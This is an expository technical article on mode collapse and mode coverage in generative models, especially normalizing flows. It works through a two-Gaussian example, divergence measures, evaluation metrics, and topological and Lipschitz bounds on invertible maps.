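# Mode collapse and mode coverage in generative models, and what the limits of invertible maps explain

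## What does it mean for a generative model to miss a mode?

A generative model is a program that produces new samples resembling those of some target distribution, such as photographs of vehicles or the shapes that a molecule takes at room temperature. Many target distributions have most of their probability in separate regions, called modes, with very little in between. For example, a molecule spends nearly all its time in a few stable shapes and hardly any moving between them. A model misses a mode when it gives almost no probability to one of these regions. No single sample reveals the omission, because a model that never generates pickup trucks may still generate excellent images of sports cars.

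An image generator that misses a mode offers less variety than its training data. The harm is greater in physics and chemistry, where researchers compute averages from the samples, because an average over half the shapes of a molecule is wrong. In *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, a tutorial review of such uses, Gabrié (2026) therefore asks that the samples include the peaks of the target, with the right spread around each peak and the right relative weights of the regions.

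Researchers explain missing modes in two main ways. The first is that the model's form prevents it from representing the modes separately. A normalizing flow, the model type at the centre of the dispute, turns a single blob of random noise into data with a continuous, invertible map, which cannot split the blob in two. The second is that the model could have represented every mode but lost some during training, because of the objective or the path the optimiser took.

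### One target, four failures

Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, each with variance 1, with means 8 apart:

$$p(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x;-4,1) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(x;4,1).$$

Half the probability lies around −4 and half around 4. The density at 0 is about 1,490 times lower than at either peak, and the whole interval from −1 to 1 holds only 0.135% of the probability. (With means 2 or less apart the two humps would merge into one, and there would be no second mode to miss.) A model of this target can fail in four different ways:

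1. It misses a mode. The model is the right-hand Gaussian alone.
2. It has both modes but the wrong weights, say 90% on the right and 10% on the left.
3. It builds a bridge, meaning that it puts probability in the empty region between the modes. Say 5% of its samples fall evenly between −1 and 1, and the other 95% follow the target.
4. It draws a mode too narrowly. The right-hand Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5 where it should have 1.

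Names for these failures vary across the field. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2024), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, use vehicles as their example. "Mode dropping" is a lack of generated pickup trucks, "mode invention" is generating implausible vehicles, and "mode shrinkage" is generating near-identical vehicles close to the average of the mode. A bridge is a case of mode invention. Kelly, Piedras and colleagues (2023) call it smearing in *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows*, and Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) call it leakage in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*.

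Wrong weights have no place of their own in that list of three, and Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, supplies one. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the target gives to mode $j$, and $q_j$ the probability that the model gives to it. Xu adds up the shortfalls,

$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j - q_j,\, 0),$$

and then splits the sum. One part comes from modes with $q_j = 0$, which the model never enters. The other comes from modes that it enters too seldom. In the running example, the model with a single Gaussian has $M = 0.5$, practically all of it from a lost mode, and the 90/10 model has $M = 0.4$, all of it from wrong weights. So the two can look about equally bad in total while needing different repairs. The split also exposes a soft edge in the whole idea of a missing mode. Xu mentions a sampler that places 1% of its probability on a mode holding 40% of the target. Strictly the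 mode is there. For most purposes it is gone, and "almost no probability" is meant to include such cases.

In loose usage, "mode collapse" can mean any of the four failures, although bridges more often have their own names. Gabrié applies the phrase to a model that covers only a subset of the modes. Xu treats that as the normal sense but also describes wrong weights as a collapse "without support loss". *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) gives mode collapse as one reason why many samples may be packed together, which is closer to the fourth failure. From here on, mode collapse means the loss of one or more modes of the target, and bridges alone do not count. A continuous invertible map cannot produce a clean gap between two modes, but a model can put samples in that gap and still cover both modes well, so evidence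 of bridges is not enough to show mode collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines "model collapse", a separate problem from mode collapse, as the degradation of generative models when successive generations train on more and more AI-generated data.

### From noise to data

A flow starts from a base distribution, nearly always a standard Gaussian. To produce a sample, the model draws a random point $z$ from the base and applies a function $g$, the generative map, to get the output $x = g(z)$. The distribution of these outputs is the pushforward of the base by $g$. The probability that an output lands in a region $A$ equals the base probability of all the points $z$ that $g$ sends into $A$. The weight of a mode in the model is therefore the share of the Gaussian's probability that $g$ sends there. In the running example, $g$ has to send half of that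 probability to the left and half to the right, with almost none in between.

This much holds for other models too. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, put generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), two other popular types that turn Gaussian noise into data by a neural network, in the same "push-forward" class as most flows. What sets a flow apart is that $g$ is invertible, with both $g$ and its inverse differentiable. The noise and the data must then have the same number of dimensions. In return, the density of every output has an exact formula, the change-of-variables formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give in the form

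$$q(x) = p_0\big(g^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J_{g^{-1}}(x)\big|.$$

Here $q$ is the density of the model, $p_0$ is the density of the base, and $J_{g^{-1}}$ is the Jacobian of the inverse map, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The formula takes the base density at the noise point that $g$ maps to $x$, then uses the determinant to correct for the change in volume. The density drops where $g$ expands space, because the same probability is spread over a larger volume, and rises where $g$ contracts it.

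For example, if the base is a standard Gaussian and $g(z) = 2z + 3$, the output is a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Its peak density is 0.399/2 ≈ 0.199, half that of the base, because $g$ doubles every length.

The example also has an obvious limit. As Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019) note in *Normalizing Flows*, a linear map of a Gaussian is always another Gaussian, so no choice of slope and offset will ever give two modes. Practical flows get their shapes by chaining many invertible layers, most of them nonlinear. (Papers also differ on which direction they call the flow. Feng and colleagues, for instance, write their map from data to noise. Here $g$ always runs from noise to data.)

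How sharply a map stretches space turns out to matter a great deal. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two points, or in symbols the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(a) - g(b)\| \le L\,\|a - b\| \quad\text{for all } a, b.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a map is its maximum steepness. The map $2z+3$ has Lipschitz constant 2, and its inverse has ½. A map is bi-Lipschitz when both constants are finite, as they are here. A map with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

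In one dimension, the Gaussian base has no hole in the middle, so a continuous $g$ that reaches both modes must spread some slice of the Gaussian across the gap between them, forming a bridge. If $g$ spreads the slice from −0.1 to 0.1 over the interval from −1 to 1, its average slope there is 10. That slice holds 8% of the Gaussian, so the bridge holds 8% of the model's probability, where the target has 0.135%. A thinner slice would leave a fainter bridge but require a steeper map. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives this explanation for the thin bridges in its trained flows, which fitted a target with one mode accurately but left bridges when the target had two or three.

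### Three ways to measure the gap

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For the model that misses the left-hand mode, the difference is largest for the event "$x$ is below 0". The target gives this event probability 0.5 and the model gives it about 0.00003, so the distance is 0.49997. The distance due to a lost mode is proportional to the mode's weight, so losing a mode that holds 1% of the target adds about 0.01, however far away that mode lies.

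The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behaves quite differently, and it depends on the order of its arguments:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

With the target as $p$ and the model as $q$, this is the forward KL. It averages over points drawn from the target, so it becomes very large if the target often produces points to which the model assigns almost no probability. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$, averages over points drawn from the model instead. It gives no weight to points the model never produces, and becomes large if the model often produces points to which the target assigns almost no probability.

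The four failures of the running example come out as follows (with natural logarithms):

| Model | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left mode missing | 0.50 | 15.3 | 0.69 |
| Weights 90/10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Bridge holding 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Right mode half as wide | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The missing mode makes forward KL about 22 times as large as reverse KL, and the ratio grows with the separation. If the means were 16 apart, the forward KL of the one-Gaussian model would be about 63, while the reverse KL would stay at 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Past a certain separation, the reverse KL from missing half of the target is effectively constant. Bridges have the opposite effect, and the 5% bridge makes reverse KL about three times as large as forward KL. Forward KL is barely sensitive to the bridge, a weakness that *Amortized Inference* also notes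 in its own training loss.

Both divergences are zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise, so they agree on the ideal model. The choice between them matters when the model cannot match the target, or has not matched it yet. Suppose the model must be a single Gaussian. Forward KL is then smallest for the Gaussian with the target's overall mean and variance, which are 0 and 17. That Gaussian covers both modes, but it puts 19% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has almost none. Its forward KL is 0.72, but its reverse KL is 2.1, three times that of the model that covers only one mode. Minimising reverse KL therefore gives a model that covers only one mode. This is the usual reason for calling forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

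A flow is far more flexible than a single Gaussian, but Gabrié holds that this textbook picture still applies to it, because the preference comes from the objective itself and a more expressive model will not remove it.

### Training from samples and training from an energy function

In practice, the choice between the two divergences depends mostly on what the modeller knows about the target. Gabrié warns that people often mix up the terms for the two possible situations.

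In the first, the modeller has data: a set of samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a target whose formula nobody knows. This is the ordinary situation for images and sound. A flow trained on data usually maximises the likelihood of the samples, that is, it minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log q(x_i),$$

which estimates the forward KL up to a constant that does not depend on the model.

In the second situation the modeller has a formula and no data. The target density is proportional to $e^{-U(x)}$, where $U$ is an energy function that a computer can evaluate at any point. What is missing is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Molecular simulation, lattice field theory and Bayesian statistics all pose problems of this kind. For the running example,

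$$U(x) = -\log\!\left(e^{-(x+4)^2/2} + e^{-(x-4)^2/2}\right).$$

Evaluating $U$ at a given point takes little compute, but it does not show where the high-probability regions are. Reverse KL suits this situation because it needs only samples from the model and the values of $U$ at those samples, and the unknown constant does not affect the optimisation.

Modes disappear in different ways in the two settings. Suppose that, during training on the energy function, the model is already close to the right-hand Gaussian. Only about one in 30,000 of its samples falls below 0, so a batch of a thousand will nearly always contain none, and the values of $U$ that reach the optimiser will give no information about a second mode. As Feng and colleagues explain, a mode absent from the model contributes no samples "and hence no gradient". Further training then only improves the fit to the mode the model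 already has.

Training on data has no such trap in the ideal case, because the exact forward KL would be infinite if the model gave exactly zero probability to a mode of the target. But the trainer never has the exact forward KL, only a sum over the samples, which leaves out any mode that was not sampled. In the running example, twenty independent draws have only about a two in a million chance of all landing in the same mode. If a mode holds 1% of the target, however, a hundred independent draws miss it 37% of the time.

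Samples in the sciences are also often not independent. They may come from a simulation that moves in small steps, and Feng and colleagues point out that such simulations can stay in the region where they started for the whole run. A flow trained on such a run would reproduce that one mode accurately and miss the others because they are absent from the data, not because of its map or training objective.

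Feng and colleagues identify two further gaps in forward KL estimated from samples, which closely match the other failures. Biased samples distort the loss, and the model can inherit the error, for instance by giving modes the wrong weights. Samples from the target also provide little information about regions where the target has almost no probability, so training can leave excess probability between the modes, forming the bridge described earlier.

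Score matching, an alternative to maximum likelihood, can miss how probability is divided between modes. It fits the gradient of the log density, called the score, instead of the density itself. In the running example, the score near 4 is very close to $-(x-4)$ whether the right-hand mode holds 50% of the probability or 90%. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) states that score matching cannot detect the relative mass of two fully separated components. When the components are only nearly separated, the information about their relative mass is in the gap between them, where there are few samples or none. Diffusion models also learn scores, but at many levels of added noise, and the modes overlap at the higher levels. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that the learned weights are still accurate.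 Wrong weights and missing modes can therefore have separate causes and are worth distinguishing.

### Precision, recall and effective sample size

Experiments on missing modes often use three scores. Two of them are precision and recall. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced them for generative models to measure mode inventing and mode dropping separately. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' version, precision is the probability that a random model output falls within the support of the target, and recall is the probability that a random target point falls within the support of the model. The support is the smallest closed set that holds all of a distribution's probability. For images, they estimate the support in the feature space of an image classifier by drawing a ball around each sample that just reaches the sample's third-nearest neighbour.

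A Gaussian's support is the whole line, so in the running example "support" has to mean the region that holds nearly all the probability. Under that definition, the model with a missing mode has precision 1 and recall ½, and the model with the 5% bridge has precision 0.95 and recall 1. The 90/10 model scores close to 1 on both, because these scores depend only on whether points lie in a region and don't measure whether the modes have the right weights.

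The remaining score, the effective sample size (ESS), is common where an energy function is available. Every sample $x_i$ from the model gets an importance weight $w_i$, the target density at that point divided by the model's density. Then

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The score is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when a few samples have nearly all the weight. The target's unknown normalizing constant cancels. Gabrié leaves out the $n$, so that version of the score ranges from 1 to the number of samples. The 90/10 model has an ESS of about 0.36, because each sample from its left-hand mode has nine times the weight of a sample from the right-hand mode. But the weights are computed only on the model's own samples, so a model that fits one mode well and produces no samples from the other can score close to 1.

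## Why can an invertible map not split one region into two?

If we remove all the probability between −1 and 1 from the running example and rescale the rest to add up to 1, we get a cut target whose support has two separate pieces, one ending at −1 and the other beginning at 1. No normalizing flow with a Gaussian base can match it. The proof uses topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching, and most of it does not require the map to be invertible.

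### Continuity alone limits the number of pieces

A set is connected if it is in one piece. More precisely, for every way of splitting it into two non-empty parts, one part contains a sequence of points that converges to a point in the other. The real line is connected, and so is the support of a Gaussian in any number of dimensions.

A continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set. Suppose that $g$ sends a connected set $S$ to two separate parts, $A$ and $B$. The points of $S$ then form two groups, those that $g$ sends to $A$ and those that it sends to $B$. Because $S$ is connected, some sequence in one group converges to a point in the other. By continuity, the outputs of that sequence converge to the output of that point, so a sequence in $A$ converges to a point of $B$ (or the reverse), which contradicts the assumption that the two parts are separate. On a line this is the intermediate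 value theorem, which says that a continuous function that takes the values −4 and 4 also takes every value in between.

Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026), in *Morphological Flow Matching*, turn this into a statement about probability: no continuous map can transform a Gaussian into a target whose support consists of two disjoint closed sets, $A$ and $B$, each with positive probability. Suppose such a map $g$ existed. If $g$ sent even one noise point outside $A$ and $B$, it would also send a small ball around that point outside them. A Gaussian gives every ball positive probability, so the model would have probability where the target has none. Every output therefore lies in $A$ or in $B$. But the set of outputs is connected, so it lies entirely in one of them, and the other gets probability zero, which contradicts the assumption that both have positive probability.

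A continuous map can therefore fail on such a target either by building a bridge between the pieces or by leaving one out. The training objective, rather than topology, can determine which failure occurs. For the cut target, the original uncut mixture is a model with a faint bridge. Its forward KL is 0.00135, but its reverse KL is infinite because it sometimes produces points that the target never does. A model that reproduces the right-hand piece and omits the left has an infinite forward KL and, as before, a reverse KL of 0.69. When the gap is truly empty, every continuous model that covers both pieces has infinite reverse KL, so minimising reverse KL leads to mode collapse.

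The proof does not use an inverse, so it also covers GANs and VAEs with continuous generators. GAN researchers raised the problem before the best-known papers on flows did. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) attributes trouble with disconnected data to neural networks' difficulty in modelling discontinuous functions. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) calls continuity "the fundamental reason" why a single generator must produce some samples outside such data. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) derives an upper bound on precision from the generator's continuity. Bridges lower precision but missing modes do not, so the bound does not show that a GAN must lose modes.

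### Invertibility adds holes and knots

A flow is more constrained than a continuous map in general, because its inverse is also continuous. A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and two sets are homeomorphic when such a map exists between them. Homeomorphic sets have the same number of pieces and the same holes.

For example, suppose the target is uniform on a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2. The ring is connected, so the argument about pieces does not apply. A GAN generator can produce a ring-shaped distribution by wrapping the plane around the ring repeatedly, which sends many noise points to the same output. A flow must send each noise point to a different output. If $D$ is a disc that holds 99% of the base distribution, $g(D)$ is also a single region without a hole. It can resemble the ring only by covering the hole with low density, which is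 another kind of bridge, or by leaving a narrow gap in the ring, like a horseshoe whose ends almost touch.

The cut can have zero width. One such map gives the output the angle $2\pi\Phi(z_1)$ and the radius $\sqrt{1+3\Phi(z_2)}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $z$. This map is smooth, no two noise points share an output, and the output is exactly uniform on the ring. The map's Lipschitz constant is about 5, but its inverse has no finite Lipschitz constant, because points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close together yet come from noise points far apart. No similar map works for a target in two pieces, because the set of outputs is connected and adding its missing boundary points never disconnects it.

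Knots also constrain maps that transform a whole space invertibly. A plain loop and a knotted loop are homeomorphic, yet no homeomorphism of three-dimensional space turns one into the other. This matters for models that place a low-dimensional shape in a higher-dimensional space before bending it. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) shows that linear maps combined with coupling flows, a common invertible design, cannot represent every such shape.

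### The map that cannot swap 1 and −1

Two papers from 2019 brought these ideas into the literature on flows. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, studied neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs). A neural ODE moves each input $x$ along the solution of

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h,t), \qquad h(0) = x,$$

where $f$ is a neural network, and outputs the position at some final time $T$. Continuous normalizing flows use a map of this kind as their generative map.

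Dupont and colleagues open with a function on the line that sends −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. No neural ODE can represent it. Let $h_1(t)$ be the path from −1 to 1 and $h_2(t)$ the path from 1 to −1. The difference $h_2 - h_1$ goes continuously from 2 to −2, so it must be zero at some moment, when the paths meet. But the equation has only one solution through any given point at any given time, so running it backwards from the meeting point cannot lead to both −1 and 1. When they trained a neural ODE on this function, it sent every input to 0, the compromise with the smallest squared error.

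The swap $x \mapsto -x$ reverses the order of points on a line, which separating modes does not require. The swap is still a homeomorphism, and a flow built from discrete layers can represent it with a single negative slope. A neural ODE on a line cannot, because it must also keep points in order. In two dimensions, it could perform the swap by rotating the plane by 180 degrees. The example therefore shows that a neural ODE's paths cannot cross, but by itself it is only weak evidence about mode collapse.

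Another example in the same paper uses a neural ODE followed by a linear layer to classify points in a disc as −1 and points in a surrounding ring as 1. The linear layer can separate the classes only if they lie on opposite sides of a straight line, but a homeomorphism of the plane always leaves the disc enclosed by the ring. With 1,000 points in the disc and 2,000 in the ring, the neural ODE still learned a good approximation eventually. Because it had to classify only a finite set of points, it could squeeze the inner points out through the gaps between the outer ones. The resulting flow was complicated, and the numerical solver needed many more steps to follow it.

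Dupont and colleagues solved this problem by adding dimensions to the input, so that the disc could move up and out of the ring. This works for classification, but *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out that a continuous normalizing flow cannot add dimensions in this way, because all its operations must be bijective.

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A RAD approach to deep mixture models* that separating one source of noise into clusters requires a generator whose Jacobian has "highly varying or infinite magnitude". They expected this to make optimisation hard and likelihoods numerically unstable. They used this argument to motivate their own model and did not prove a theorem.

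### What a close approximation requires

An exact match is more than anyone needs in practice. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2020), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, therefore asked what happens as a model approaches a target of the wrong topology. They measure steepness in both directions at once. The bi-Lipschitz constant of $g$, written $\mathrm{BiLip}\,g$, is the smallest $M \ge 1$ for which

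$$\frac1M\,\|a-b\| \;\le\; \|g(a)-g(b)\| \;\le\; M\,\|a-b\| \quad\text{for all } a, b.$$

For an invertible map it equals the larger of the Lipschitz constants of $g$ and $g^{-1}$.

Let $\mu$ be the base distribution, $P$ the target, and $g_1, g_2, \dots$ a sequence of maps, for instance the successive states of a model in training. Write $g_n\#\mu$ for the pushforward of $\mu$ by $g_n$. Theorem 2.1 of Cornish and colleagues is then:

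$$\text{if } \operatorname{supp}\mu \not\cong \operatorname{supp}P \ \text{ and }\ g_n\#\mu \to P, \quad\text{then}\quad \mathrm{BiLip}\,g_n \to \infty,$$

where $\not\cong$ means "is not homeomorphic to". In words, if the supports of the base and the target differ in topology, a model can approach the target to any accuracy only if its map or the inverse of its map becomes arbitrarily steep. The convergence is weak convergence, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function under the model approaches its average under the target. It follows whenever the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance goes to zero, so the theorem holds for essentially any training objective.

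The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the bi-Lipschitz constants stay below some $M$ while the models converge to $P$. Since this bounds the steepness of all the maps, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives a subsequence that converges to a limiting map $g_\infty$. The same bound $M$ holds for $g_\infty$, so it is a homeomorphism onto its image. It also transforms $\mu$ into $P$. The supports of $\mu$ and $P$ are therefore homeomorphic, which contradicts the assumption that they are not.

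The theorem covers much more than missing modes. A uniform target on the interval from 0 to 1 has a single piece and no holes, but its support is not homeomorphic to the whole line because it is bounded and contains its endpoints. The map $\Phi$ produces this target exactly and has a maximum slope of 0.4, while the slope of its inverse grows without bound near 0 and 1. A diverging bi-Lipschitz constant alone therefore doesn't show that a model has trouble with modes.

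The same proof gives a stronger result when the target is in several pieces. The existence and continuity of $g_\infty$ depend only on the upper bound, which limits the steepness of $g$ itself, and a continuous $g_\infty$ already contradicts a disconnected target. So the Lipschitz constant of the generative map must go to infinity, whether or not the map is invertible. Salmona and colleagues similarly conclude that no map with a finite Lipschitz constant transforms a Gaussian exactly into a distribution with disconnected support. The limit on separate pieces therefore also applies to GANs, whose generators need not be bijective. Cornish and colleagues' remark that their theorem seems less of a problem for GANs is true for holes in the target, but not for separate pieces.

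### A mixture of Gaussians has no empty gap

The uncut running example does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2.1. Its density is low at 0 but positive everywhere, so its support is the whole line, the same as the base's, and there is no topological obstacle.

A density can have two peaks without having an empty space between them. A target density proportional to $e^{-U(x)}$ is positive wherever the energy $U$ is finite, so the strict impossibility does not arise for most of the molecular and physical targets in this field. Papers often overlook this. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) argues that a flow cannot turn a Gaussian into "two or more disconnected peaks" without infinite gradients or singularities. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026) argues that a flow with a one-mode base and a target with several modes must put probability in "the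 empty space between modes", and counts this as an error. Both arguments are right if the space between the peaks has zero probability. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* correctly notes that for a Gaussian base and a Gaussian-mixture target "this is not a strict obstruction".

Papamakarios and colleagues construct an exact invertible map from the base distribution to any target density that is positive everywhere and has differentiable conditional distribution functions. They first transform a sample $x$ from the target by replacing each coordinate, in order, with the probability of a value no larger than it, given the coordinates before it. The result is uniform on the unit cube. The same procedure transforms the base distribution to uniform, and following it with the inverse of the target's transformation gives a smooth invertible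 map from the base to the target.

In one dimension the recipe is $g(z) = F^{-1}(\Phi(z))$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the target. For the running example, $F(x) = \tfrac12\Phi(x+4) + \tfrac12\Phi(x-4)$, which gives these values:

| Noise $z$ | Output $g(z)$ | Slope of $g$ at $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,981 |
| 0.0017 | 1.00 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 1.59 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 5.4 |
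| 0.5 | 3.70 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 1.1 |

Negative $z$ gives the same outputs with a minus sign. The graph has two long arms with slopes not far above 1, joined by an almost vertical stretch at the centre. Outputs between −1 and 1 come from a slice of noise only 0.0034 wide, which holds 0.135% of the Gaussian, the same share that the target has between −1 and 1. The model therefore has both modes with the right weights and no excess probability between them. The obstacle is the map's maximum slope of 2,981, and Salmona and colleagues prove that no other map from a Gaussian to this target has a smaller maximum slope.

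Cornish and colleagues knew that Theorem 2.1 stops short of such targets, and their Corollary 2.2 extends it. Let $P^0$ be a distribution whose support is not homeomorphic to that of the base, such as the cut version of the running example. Let $\rho$ be a distance between distributions that goes to zero exactly when they converge weakly. Then there is a function $M(\varepsilon)$ that grows to infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, such that for every target $P$ and map $g$,

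$$\rho(P, P^0) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \rho(g\#\mu, P) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{imply}\quad \mathrm{BiLip}\,g \ge M(\varepsilon).$$

In words, if the target is close to a distribution of the wrong topology, and the model is close to the target, then the map or its inverse must be steep. The proof takes one more step, since the model is then within $2\varepsilon$ of $P^0$ and Theorem 2.1 applies to $P^0$. (The remedy in the same paper gives up the single bijection.)

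The corollary gives no formula for $M(\varepsilon)$, which also depends on the choice of $P^0$. Being close to a disconnected distribution does not by itself make a target hard to produce. The mixture is within 0.00135 of its cut version in total variation distance. Removing the slice between −0.0017 and 0.0017 from a standard Gaussian gives a disconnected distribution that is equally close to the original. The identity map, with slope 1, produces the standard Gaussian exactly, whereas the mixture needs a slope of 2,981. The two removed slices have the same probability, but the mixture's is about 600 times as wide.

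## How steep must a map be to keep modes apart?

The theorem of Cornish and colleagues shows that the steepness must grow without limit, but not how fast. To calculate how steep the map must be, we need to know how wide and how empty the gap between the modes is, and how little of the Gaussian's probability can lie along a cut that divides it in two. Geometers found this minimum in the 1970s, and nearly all the bounds in this section follow from their result.

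### The cheapest way to cut a Gaussian

The map $g$ sends some noise points to the left-hand mode and others to the right-hand mode. Points near the boundary between these two groups land in the gap and form the bridge, so the bridge can be faint only if little of the Gaussian's probability lies near that boundary.

Let $S$ be a region of noise space with Gaussian probability $s$, and let $S_r$ be the same region enlarged by every point within distance $r$ of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

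$$\mu(S_r) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s) + r\big).$$

The right-hand side is what a flat cut gives, with $S$ on one side of a straight line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. No other shape of the same probability gains less when it grows. For a very thin layer of thickness $r$ around $S$, the inequality becomes a minimum of $r\,I(s)$, where

$$I(s) = \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s)\big)$$

and $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The value of $I$ is 0.399 for a cut into halves, 0.175 for a piece holding 10% and 0.027 for a piece holding 1%. So a layer 0.01 thick along any boundary between two halves holds about 0.4% of the probability or more, and a small piece has a much cheaper boundary than a large one.

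In the plane, for example, a disc of radius 1.18 around the origin also holds half the probability. Its edge carries a probability of 0.589 per unit of thickness, about 48% more than a straight line through the origin. The inequality does not depend on the dimension, so adding noise dimensions does not lower the minimum probability per unit of thickness that a boundary must carry to cut the Gaussian in half.

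### The steepness of an exact match

Suppose that $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. If a noise point lies within $r/L$ of a point that $g$ sends into a region $A$, then $g$ sends it to within $r$ of $A$. Salmona and colleagues combine this with the isoperimetric inequality. Writing $q(A)$ for the model's probability of $A$, and $A_r$ for $A$ enlarged by $r$, they get

$$q(A_r) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q(A)) + r/L\big).$$

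For very small $r$, this means that $L$ times the model's probability per unit of thickness at the edge of $A$ is at least $I(q(A))$.

Now take two equal Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are $D$ apart, and let $A$ be all the points nearer to the left-hand mean. An exact model has $q(A) = \tfrac12$, so the right-hand side is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. At the midpoint the target has a probability per unit of thickness of only $e^{-D^2/8}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Dividing gives the equal-weight case of their Corollary 2:

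$$L \;\ge\; e^{D^2/8}.$$

| Distance $D$ between means | Target probability within 1 of the midpoint (on a line) | Least steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 90 |
| 8 | 0.135% | 2,981 |
| 10 | 0.0032% | 268,000 |

Because the exponent contains the square of the distance, moving the means from 8 apart to 10 apart multiplies the steepness by 90.

The exact one-dimensional map given earlier, $F^{-1}(\Phi(z))$, known as the monotone map, attains this bound. Its slope at $z$ is $\varphi(z)$ divided by the target density at $g(z)$. At $z = 0$, the numerator is largest and the denominator is at its minimum between the peaks, and their ratio is exactly $e^{D^2/8}$. In more dimensions, one can apply the same map along the line joining the two means and leave the other coordinates unchanged, so the table is exact there too. The monotone map is also the least steep for other one-dimensional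 targets, but Salmona and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for its higher-dimensional counterpart, the optimal transport map.

Rescaling the data does little to reduce the required steepness. If the modes have standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound becomes $\sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}$, so dividing the data in the running example by their overall standard deviation of 4.12 still leaves a required steepness of 723.

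Unequal weights lower the bound, but by less than the corollary's factor of $e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)^2/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of one mode. For a mode that holds 1% of the target, with means 8 apart, the corollary gives a bound of 199. This is too low because the proof always cuts at the midpoint, while the target's density is lowest closer to the smaller mode. The best cut gives a bound of about 1,190, which is the least steepness possible in one dimension. Modeling a rare mode exactly therefore requires a map nearly as steep as for a common one, even though omitting the rare mode produces a total variation error of only 0.01.

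### What a map of limited steepness gets wrong

Designers often limit a map's steepness because a steep map amplifies small errors in its input, including rounding errors. In many GANs, they also constrain the generator's slope to stabilise training. So it is useful to know how good a model can be under such a limit.

Take a target in two separate pieces with equal weights, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between their nearest points. Corollary 5 of Salmona and colleagues then states that

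$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2L}\right) - \frac12 .$$

With $\Delta = 8$, the total variation distance is at least 0.155 if the map's steepness is capped at 10, and at least 0.016 if it is capped at 100. Leaving out one of the pieces gives a distance of 0.5.

Salmona and colleagues note that their bound is not tight, because it ignores the fact that probability in the bridge must be missing from the modes. Including it is not hard. Noise points that $g$ sends to different pieces are at least $\Delta/L$ apart, so if the pieces receive probabilities $a$ and $b$, the isoperimetric inequality gives

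$$\Phi^{-1}(a) + \Phi^{-1}(b) \;\le\; -\frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

The smallest total variation distance that this allows is $\Phi(\Delta/L) - \tfrac12$, which is 0.288 for a cap of 10 and 0.032 for a cap of 100, about twice the values from Corollary 5. If each piece is a single point, one at −4 and one at 4, a map with a cap of 10 attains this minimum by staying at −4 for negative $z$, rising with slope 10 until $z = 0.8$, and then staying at 4. The resulting model has both modes but is still poor, because it gives one mode its full 50% and the other only 21%, with the remaining 29% in the bridge.

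The same inequality limits precision. If the model gives the two pieces equal probability, then

$$\text{precision} \;\le\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2L}\right),$$

which is 0.69 for a cap of 10 and 0.97 for a cap of 100. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* proved its upper bound on precision from the isoperimetric inequality in this way, and called it a "no free lunch" theorem.

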